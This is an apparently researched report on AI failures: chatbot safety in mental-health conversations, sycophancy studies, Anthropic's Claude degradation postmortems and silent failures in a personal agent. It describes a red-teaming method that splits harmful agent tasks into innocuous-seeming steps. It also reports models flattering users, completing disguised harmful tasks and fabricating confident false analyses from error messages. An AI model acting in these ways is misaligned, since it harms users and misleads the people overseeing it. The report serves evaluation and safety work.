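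Lawsuits against OpenAI contain related allegations. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, one lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. The count alone does not establish that ChatGPT encouraged him, since it could include referrals to a helpline. Yang and colleagues mention other cases that led to lawsuits, involving a murder-suicide and delusions that a chatbot allegedly reinforced.

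Conversations of this kind are a tiny share of the total. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At those rates, the 500 million weekly users reported that April would include 350,000 people in the first group and 750,000 in the second. A week-long A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about 7 and 15, far too few to compare two versions of a model.

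OpenAI therefore also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. On those about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that followed its rules rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. On those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, it rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations.

Less than seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate already above 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the two tests must have differed considerably. OpenAI gave no starting rates for the second test, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe answers remained. The 2026 update also lets ChatGPT keep short, temporary notes about serious warning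 signs, so that it can recognise a risk that emerges over several conversations.

The same weakness matters more when a model can act as well as talk. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 365 harmful tasks for AI agents that use a file system, a web browser, a database, a command terminal or the note-taking program Notion. They used a language model to rewrite each task as a series of harmless-looking instructions, 3.19 on average. For example, an agent that refuses a plainly destructive command may run it if an earlier instruction named the command "backup".

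All six models in the main comparison completed more of the harmful tasks in multi-turn form, by 16 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at 27.1 points, and smallest for DeepSeek-v3.2, at 8.8. But DeepSeek still had the worst result overall, completing 89% of the multi-turn tasks compared with 51% for GPT-5.2, so a small increase can mean that a model was already unsafe at the start.

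Disguise explains some of the increase, but conversation length seems to matter too. In a test on 70 tasks, the researchers inserted simple, unrelated requests between the harmful steps, and Claude's completion rate rose as the conversation got longer. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, 2026) found a similar vulnerability in office work. Its tests began with harmless file edits and introduced a risky request later, and 44.4% of the attacks succeeded across nine models.

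Both benchmarks use requests designed to lead the agent into harm, whereas someone in distress is not trying to defeat a safeguard. The benchmarks therefore support the claim that single-instruction tests understate the risk more strongly than the claim that ordinary users will cause the same failures.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and adapted to each reply. For instance, the user might want the model to justify manipulated test data and mention anxiety about a performance review. In the 390 scenarios that tested sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64%. In 94% of the failures the researchers cited, the fault came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them.

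These rates are higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. The rates are more useful for comparing models, though the comparison is less fair to that DeepSeek model, which was also one of the eight models.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3% and Gemini's to 7%. But Gemini then ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances, or overrode their choices, in 42% of the scenarios that tested for this, up from 5.5%. A company that measured only sycophancy would have counted the colder model as a clear improvement, much as the flattering model did better in OpenAI's approval figures. A third instruction, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced sycophancy by about half or more in four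 models without making them colder. But the researchers had tuned this instruction on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that models could also start to reject valid corrections. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for this and never found it, even with the accuracy instruction.

In real conversations, sycophancy is concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic found it in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by Willison. These subjects often have no agreed answer to check against, and the model receives only one side's account of a quarrel.

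There has been some progress on overt praise since GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn conversations through the ChatGPT website. The average score for overt praise was 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5. But overt praise is the easiest kind of sycophancy to notice. Klem and Peters measured less obvious kinds, such as softening deserved criticism or accepting a user's one-sided account.

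They also compared the websites that the public uses with the APIs, the connections through which developers and most researchers reach the same models.

| Model | Sycophantic responses on the website | Sycophantic responses through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

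Some of these responses are ordinary tact, so the percentages probably overstate the harm. Tact is less likely to explain the gap between the two columns, because the questions were the same. A researcher who tested ChatGPT only through the API would have underestimated the rate the public saw by 18 percentage points. Websites add their own system prompts, memory and other settings to a model, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these, if any, caused the difference.

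## Two periods of degraded Claude answers, 2025 and 2026

A model's answers can get worse even if nobody retrains it. Twice within nine months, users of Claude complained that it had become less capable, and each time its developer, Anthropic, eventually traced the problem to three separate faults in the software around the model. Anthropic explained the first episode in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and the second in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

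### Between the model and the user

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed once training ends. Several layers of software use those weights to produce an answer, and a change in any layer can change the answer.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the first layers are part of the product. The program combines the user's request with a system prompt and the earlier conversation, including the reasoning Claude wrote before its previous actions. Engineers call choosing what to keep or drop *context management*. The program also sends an effort setting, which affects how long the model reasons before it acts.

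A router then passes the request to one of many servers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own optimised code. On the chip, the model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Sampling code discards the least likely tokens and picks one of the others at random, favouring the more probable ones. The server repeats this until the answer is complete.

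An evaluation that calls the model directly skips the product layers, and one that runs on a separate test server may skip the router as well.

### Three faults in the servers

On 5 August 2025 the router began misrouting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming option to read a million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky". Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

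The second fault, a misconfiguration of the Google chips, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The history of the third fault goes further back, to December 2024, when engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on Google chips, even at a setting that should always choose it. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

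But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The fault made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), and the fault behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools. They confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and later found user reports about Opus 3 that fitted it. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

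The public learned of the faults in stages. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two faults on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and described both as resolved. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3. Its postmortem of 17 September described three faults.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of 2026 were in the product layers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and on 7 April the company restored high effort. Staff had known about the change from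 the start but took five weeks to recognise that the trade-off was a bad one.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to speed up resuming a session after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude could still see what it had done, but less and less of why it had done it, and it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the servers from reusing stored computation, which probably explains why some users used up their allowances faster than expected.

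On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a similar drop in two models.

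Anthropic did not publish the day staff recognised each fault, so the time until the fix is only an upper limit on how long the company took to detect each fault.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Longest possible time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 days, 17 days |
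| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

A fault that produces error messages is much easier to find, because software can count failed requests automatically but counts a poor answer as a success. According to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail unusually often on 27 November 2026. The company deployed a fix six minutes after its first public notice.

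### Why the checks missed them

Most of these were gray failures, which users noticed but Anthropic's own checks missed. In 2025 those checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and *canary* releases, which give a new version to a small group of users first. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small real drop in quality is hard to detect.

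Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid the damage. For example, Claude might make a bad edit, see a test fail and repair the code. An evaluation that checks only the finished program would record a pass, even though a user would have waited longer and used more of their allowance. Also counting the failed attempts would make the evaluation more sensitive.

Privacy rules limited what engineers could read, particularly when users had not submitted a conversation as feedback. These rules are sensible, but they leave engineers with very little information when a user complains on a public forum without submitting the conversation.

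In 2026 a bug that discarded reasoning in Claude Code got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by employees. Many staff used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

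The problem also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but such sessions were normal for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the programmer Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on one computer and estimated that they took up more prompting time than new ones. Automated tests usually start from a fresh session, so they would miss the problem unless they included a long pause.

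The faults overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. On 1 September 2025, one Sonnet 4 user might have been on the wrong server, another might have seen stray Thai text, and a Haiku user might have received badly sampled answers. Most people had no trouble. Repairing one fault left the others in place, so a correct repair could look like a failed one. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

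### How large a trial has to be

A small canary release can easily miss a rare fault altogether. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the probability that 100 independent requests all avoid it is

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

So a 100-request trial would miss the fault about 45% of the time. A trial of 1,000 would almost certainly include a few bad answers. But with sticky routing, requests are not independent. If all 100 came from one conversation and stayed on one server, the trial would miss the fault about 99% of the time.

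Including a bad request is also different from noticing it, because even a healthy model fails some tasks. Testers therefore have to compare success rates, and the number of tasks they need depends on the size of the drop. Suppose they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the old version succeeds at a rate *p₁* and the new one at *p₂*, and each gets its own independent tasks, the number needed per version is about

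*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

For a fall from 70% to 67%, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.221) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

The early misrouting would have been far harder to detect this way. If the wrong server cut the success rate from 70% to 50%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 1.3 million tasks per version. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the rate would fall by 3.2 points and about 3,300 tasks would be enough. Checking where each request went would take much less work than running either set of tasks.

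Testers can reduce the numbers by giving both versions the same tasks. Many tasks are easy for both or too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which version is better. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter. If they disagree on a share *f* of tasks, the number needed for a three-point drop is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*f* − 0.03²) / 0.03².

If the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the test needs about 865 tasks. The new version would fail about 56 that the old one solved and solve about 30 that the old one failed, and the test checks whether chance could explain that imbalance. With 20% disagreement, the number of tasks needed rises to about 1,740. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would disagree on 43% of tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

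*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied a paired test of this kind to open models that engineers had compressed to save computing power. The test detected a drop of only 0.3 points on a set of about 20,000 questions. Rerunning an unchanged model, or moving it to different hardware, changed the verdict on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, so some disagreement doesn't mean the model has got worse. In one benchmark, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed verdict in ten slightly randomised runs. Removing such questions nearly halves the computation the test needs and loses little information.

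Agents that work through long tasks usually vary more from run to run, which makes pairing less effective. Running each task several times helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which ten runs instead of one reduce the smallest gap that 198 questions can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But testers have to average the runs for each question, because counting every run as a new question makes the result look more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can correct for this and calculate how many questions a test needs.

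Miller worked at Anthropic and recommended paired comparisons nine months before the misrouting began, so the company had access to the right statistical method. But running a thousand long programming tasks before every change to a server or a prompt is expensive, and engineers are unlikely to do it for a traffic change they regard as routine.

### Complaints as a signal

Users noticed both episodes before Anthropic could explain them. Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August because the first reports looked like normal variation. In 2026, it began investigating reports in early March and took about a month to fix the first cause.

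A wave of complaints does not always prove a fault. In a Hacker News discussion from January 2026, copied by frontpage, a developer of another AI product wrote that heavy users always believe the model is getting worse, even when every available measure shows otherwise. The developer had sometimes announced an improvement before it was live, and users immediately praised the difference. People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, and their software projects grow.

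The discussion was about an independent tracker, run by MarginLab, that tested Claude Code every day and had recorded a drop of about 4% over the past month. A co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, said the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks, once a day. With so few tasks, the daily score had to move by 14 points before the site marked the change as significant. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

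Complaints would be more useful if a company could match them to its records. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 3% of answers from a misconfigured server. If that server handles 0.8% of requests, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.016%, too little for anyone to notice. If the company could sort the same complaints by server, it would see that one server had three times the normal rate. Anthropic acknowledged that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes.

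Complaints also depend on somebody watching the output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. As people leave agents to work alone for longer, complaints will probably arrive later.

### Stella Laurenzo's figures

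The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo filed it publicly on 2 April 2026, and it drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. It relied on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file.

benvanik (2026) posted a full version of the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude produced it from "my extensive data". The sessions, which came from one heavy user's work on four software projects, may therefore be benvanik's own.

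| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures describe how Claude worked as well as whether it finished, so they can reveal a decline that does not show up in a pass rate. For example, an agent that edits files without reading them may still complete the task after the user corrects it several times.

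The timing only partly fits Anthropic's explanation. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 1.7 in the week of 16 March, but about two thirds of that fall came before 4 March, when Anthropic made the first of its three changes. InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for the three changes. That is reasonable for the symptoms in March, but none of the changes can explain the decline in February.

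Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, offered another explanation. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny also rejected the suggestion in the analysis that Anthropic had cut reasoning when it began hiding it from users in March, saying this change affected only the display. The estimated fall in reasoning had already reached 67% by late February, before the hiding began, so the display change can't account for that estimate.

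About five hours later, after reading five user-submitted transcripts, Cherny reported that every request had used high effort, but that Claude had done no reasoning at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. One user who did so reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes, so its explanation may be incomplete.

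Laurenzo's figures have weaknesses too. The baseline period works out at only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the later period. By March the user was also running many more agents at once, across more projects, and may have supervised each one less carefully. The logs also seem incomplete, since they contain 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model, and every prompt needs at least one request.

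A script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. This striking count is one of the least informative numbers in the analysis, because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour and chose the phrases it looked for from incidents that had already occurred. The analysis is good evidence that this user's experience got much worse, but weaker evidence about how much of the change came from Claude.

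Anthropic's early replies did little to reassure users. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. Some had missed the notice about the effort setting, including one who told Cherny that the lower default effort had led to about a day of repair work.

### Whether the promised changes worked

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers that customers use and better tools for investigating feedback. Six months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. The earlier changes had strengthened the servers, where the 2025 faults arose, and in 2026 the company could confirm immediately that the servers were working properly. The new faults arose in a different layer, so they don't mean that the earlier changes had failed.

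The second set of promises covers the product. Anthropic said that more staff would use the exact public build, that every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and that changes which might reduce intelligence would be tested for longer and released gradually. It also improved its automated code review. When staff gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code it needed, the model found the bug that discarded reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but reviewing a change already known to be faulty is easier than checking hundreds of ordinary changes.

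Of these measures, the broader evaluations have the best support, because they detected the effect of the brevity instruction after a narrower set had missed it. The gradual releases are harder to judge because they help with a fault that affects everyone in the trial group, but, as the earlier calculation shows, a three-point drop would go undetected if the group were too small.

Little evidence has appeared since then on whether the changes worked. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who said that the brevity text was still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. It treats the user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround countered five supposed problems at once, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects forum posts from September 2026 in which some users again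 called new Claude models worse than the old ones and others defended the new models. Complaints like these would probably appear whether or not the new checks were working.

Outsiders can monitor some of this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that requests the probabilities of a single token from a service every hour and checks them for shifts. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 connections to models from ten providers. The method works only where a provider reveals those probabilities, and its results don't distinguish improvements from faults. It would also have missed all three changes to Claude Code, because an outside monitor sends its own prompts directly to the model.

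Anthropic could test its new checks with seeded errors. For example, it could put the bug that discarded reasoning back into an internal build without telling the staff who monitor quality, and measure how many days they take to find it.

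## Silent failures in a personal-assistant agent

Anthropic had many users who could report problems, but a personal assistant may have only one, and a failure that this person overlooks can continue for months. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed record of such failures. It covers eight weeks of them in an assistant that Wei Wu, an independent researcher, built and uses.

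The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It connects OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, to language models from eight providers. Wu talks to it through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled programs collect material, add to a store of more than 1,100 notes and send Wu regular digests.

Wu developed the system with Claude. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, each of which checks a small piece of code by itself, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system every day with written rules for how it should be built and run. That is a lot of checking for a system with one user, yet the tests and checks reported no problem during most of the failures.

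### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Each reached live use and continued for a time while every automatic indicator was green. Wu groups them by how the error escaped notice, because the same mistakes recurred in unrelated jobs.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or its software | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A Mac text tool crashed on malformed characters and stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
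| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program relied on the order of lines in a model's answer, so one missing line put all later text in the wrong place |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of detail | 5 | An alert read "502: Bad Gateway", although the original response gave the cause, an exhausted free quota |
| Fabrication | 4 | The assistant announced a software release that had never happened |
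| Missed steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu reports that failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, although the study also mentions a nine-hour outage in which all three alarms failed. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive were failing because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. The 60 days include time spent diagnosing the failure as well as detecting it. The developers tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so they must have known about the failure long before day 60. Part of the delay arose because macOS was also blocking their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the developers' software recorded as normal.

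### An invented platform crisis

One of the four fabrications began with a malformed character. A nightly job called "dream" uses language models to look for themes across about 290 notes, and some text it had copied from elsewhere contained half of a two-part character code. The program that prepares requests crashed on this character while writing a file, leaving the request incomplete. The server rejected it with error 400 (bad request).

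The job's logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel a program uses for its results. The script that had started this step saved everything from that channel as the model's findings, so the saved file contained lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of themes from the notes.

Another model call then looked for connections between the findings. The model received a list of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest, and no test or check reported a problem.

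This is the *fail-plausible* pattern, in which an internal error produces fluent but false output. As in an ordinary gray failure, the monitor detects no problem, but here the user also sees output that convincingly suggests the system is working.

The other three fabrications fit that definition less closely. In one, the system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as a normal message. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give a system program full access to the disk. The invented software release started from true information, a list of recent research papers with no source label. In the fourth, a model call failed, and a simple script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. So only two of the four involved a model turning an error or an alert into a false statement.

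Wu argues that the models in these cases continued the text they received, as their training had prepared them to do, and that the remedy is to keep error messages out of that text. The wording of the request also matters. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on 15 real online services that sometimes returned bad data without an error message. When software attached a warning to suspect data, the agents became less confident but usually gave an answer anyway. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. In Wu's dream job, the model was asked for connections and received no warning, so it had little reason to reply that there was nothing to connect.

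### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of an incident into three: the *trigger*, the event that starts it; the *amplifier*, the design flaw that spreads it; and the *concealer*, what hides it until a person notices. In the invented crisis, the trigger was the malformed character, and the amplifier was the logging function that mixed error messages with results. The concealer was probably the lack of a check comparing the digest with its sources.

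This split helps in choosing what to repair. Removing the bad character would fix one trigger, but copied text will always contain others. Sending log messages to the separate error channel keeps all error messages out of the results, whatever their cause. That repair took three characters of code, and Wu considers it the most important of the four made after the incident.

Fixing one instance of a mistake often did not prevent others. The developers once fixed a script that used a piece of code without loading it first, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu therefore recommends turning each lesson into a general rule and then into a scanner, a program that searches all the code for violations. By June there were 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no failure covered by a scanner had recurred, though most of the scanners had been running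 for a few weeks at most.

Wu reports that nearly every incident had a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, but the developers' procedure required them to name all three before fixing anything. The scheme's fit to the 22 incidents is therefore not evidence that failures naturally have three parts, though it works well as a checklist, much like Reason's latent conditions.

### Failures between components

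According to Wu, the longest-lasting failures arose from interactions between simple, correct parts rather than inside complicated ones. In the 13-hour failure, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file it had named HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was using it as a scratch file, but OpenClaw reserves that name. If the file contains any text, OpenClaw instructs the model to reply with a short code when nothing needs attention, and another program removes the code before sending the reply. Every part worked as designed, as on the Mars Polar Lander, but the model answered every message with the code and the user received nothing.

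Unit tests rarely catch this kind of fault because the developer who misunderstands the environment the program runs in usually also writes the test. In another incident, a program looked for a list of jobs in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else, so the program fell back on a cruder method for five days. Its tests passed throughout because they put the list where the developers wrongly expected it to be.

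Testing every combination is impractical. Forty jobs form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, before counting the model providers, the operating system and the messaging apps. In most of these combinations the parts never interact, but the developers have to know in which ones they do.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a similar fault in a business system. The first step matched a client to a wrong but nearly identical record. Later steps fetched that record's profile and applied risk rules to it, and each passed its own validation. The more steps the system completed, the more consistent the wrong result looked, and staff took several days to notice unusual patterns in the decisions. The mechanism is plausible, but Pandey does not name the system, so nobody can check the details.

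Wu also makes the broader claim that whether a fault is silent depends on where it lies, not on how complex the code is. The evidence for this is weaker, because the study does not measure complexity and leaves out faults that tests caught early, which are likely to be the ones inside a single component.

Extra safeguards can also create new gaps between components. To stop jobs going missing from the schedule, the developers built a program that compared the official list of jobs with the computer's schedule and corrected any difference. Because the two recorded a job differently, the program added a duplicate entry three times. Wu no longer lets audits change anything, and tries to remove an old mechanism before adding a new one.

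### What readers notice and audits miss

A person found about 70% of the incidents by looking at what the assistant had sent. Wu would notice that a digest seemed shallow, or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. This worked so well that Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to use the assistant as an ordinary user would, without programming. The percentage is approximate and, as Wu acknowledges, may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu was studying the assistant's failures, and most people read automatic digests less suspiciously.

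Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. Guards added afterwards would fully or largely block a repeat of 13 of the 15. Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

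That is plausible, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The study included only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so a review was almost certain to find that the checks hadn't prevented them. If the checks had stopped 85 of 100 potential failures before live use, the remaining 15 would still produce a score of zero. The study doesn't show how many failures the checks prevented.

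### Breaking the system to test its guards

If a guard never raises an alarm, nothing may be wrong, or the guard may be broken. To find out which, Wu deliberately breaks whatever the guard protects, checks whether the alarm goes off and then undoes the damage. Wu calls this *sabotage validation*. It uses the same idea as seeded errors but tests automatic checks instead of human reviewers.

When Wu sabotaged the system to test a new check, the check still passed. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a file, but 67 of the 827 checks (about 8%) had it in a field with a different name. For months, the program had run an empty instruction for each of those 67 checks and recorded a pass.

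Wu also introduced 16 faults into the system in one exercise. The guards caught all 16 only after the first round revealed gaps and the developers filled them. The final result is therefore weak evidence that the guards would catch faults nobody has thought of.

The sabotage also has to be realistic. Wu later found an alert that was meant to warn when no language model was available, but it searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert had passed its test because the test supplied the phrase. Disconnecting the models for a minute would have revealed the problem.

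### An automatic reader

If people find most silent failures by reading the output, a program might do some of that reading. Wu's *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (October 2026) reports an attempt to build such an observer. It checks the assistant's output once a day with five fixed rules drawn from past incidents. For example, one rule looks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another looks for the same filler repeated three or more times. When a rule matches, a language model judges the text. The model must support any failure it reports with an exact quotation, and software discards quotations that do not appear in the text.

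The rules caught all six known examples of fail-plausible output and flagged none of the four sound outputs. They missed all four examples of failures they were not designed to catch, such as an invented conference acceptance. Both results are unsurprising because the developers wrote the rules from the same incidents that supplied the known examples.

Wu presents the language model as one possible way to recognise new kinds of fabrication, but by default it receives only texts that a rule has already flagged. It can reject false alarms, but it can't catch an invented conference acceptance that triggers no rule unless Wu also gives it a sample of unflagged texts. That would cost more, since a day without flags currently requires no model calls.

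Wu labelled 24 incidents and found that 16 were invisible to the observer by design, because they produced no false text for the user. Three were fully within its reach and five partly. Yet people had found about 70% of the original 22 incidents, roughly 15, by looking at the output. If at most eight involved readable content, people must have found about seven in some other way, probably by noticing that something was missing. A much simpler program that checks for each day's expected messages and reports any that don't arrive could catch some of these.

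Wu first ran the observer in a trial mode where its findings affected nothing. On its first run, it raised a false alarm about star ratings, which repeat for good reason, and the developers corrected the rule. After 26 days without another alarm, they let its findings affect the assistant's quality scores. They had written down in advance how they would judge the results. The observer raised no alerts in the next 12 days of observations, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined.

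Twelve quiet days are weak evidence either way. Suppose that incidents within the observer's reach occur independently, at a rate of three every eight weeks, which is roughly the earlier pace. The probability of none in *t* days is

*e*^(−3*t*/56),

which is 0.53 for 12 days. By 5 October the observer had recorded another 56 days without an alert. For all 68 days the probability falls to 0.03, so either Wu's other defences had made these failures rarer or the observer was missing some.

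The five rules missed at least one failure because none of them covered credibility labels. On 18 August the human operator noticed that a nightly digest contained an invented credibility label for its sources and rated a social media post as more reliable than it was. The developers added a sixth rule the same day, and it flags both errors in that digest.

By the end of the 12 days, the observer had also produced ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a digest and reported the digest as incomplete because the sample ended mid-word. For about two months, its own tests added made-up failures to its live records. On the day its findings were due to start affecting the quality scores, they arrived too late to be included, although the reports listed them as counted. The developers found nearly all ten by auditing the code, tracing data and reading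 the observer's reports sceptically.

An eleventh followed in September, when the operator also found a much longer failure elsewhere in the system. Two jobs had been saving notes that contained only a command option instead of the intended content. Over about five months they produced 327 of these notes, which entered the search index and the nightly digest. The operator found them by chance, after asking an unrelated question and seeing a count of zero that should have been positive. The failure must have begun around late April, during the first study, but nobody knew about it when Wu counted 22 incidents, the longest of them silent for 60 days.

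### Evidence from other agent systems

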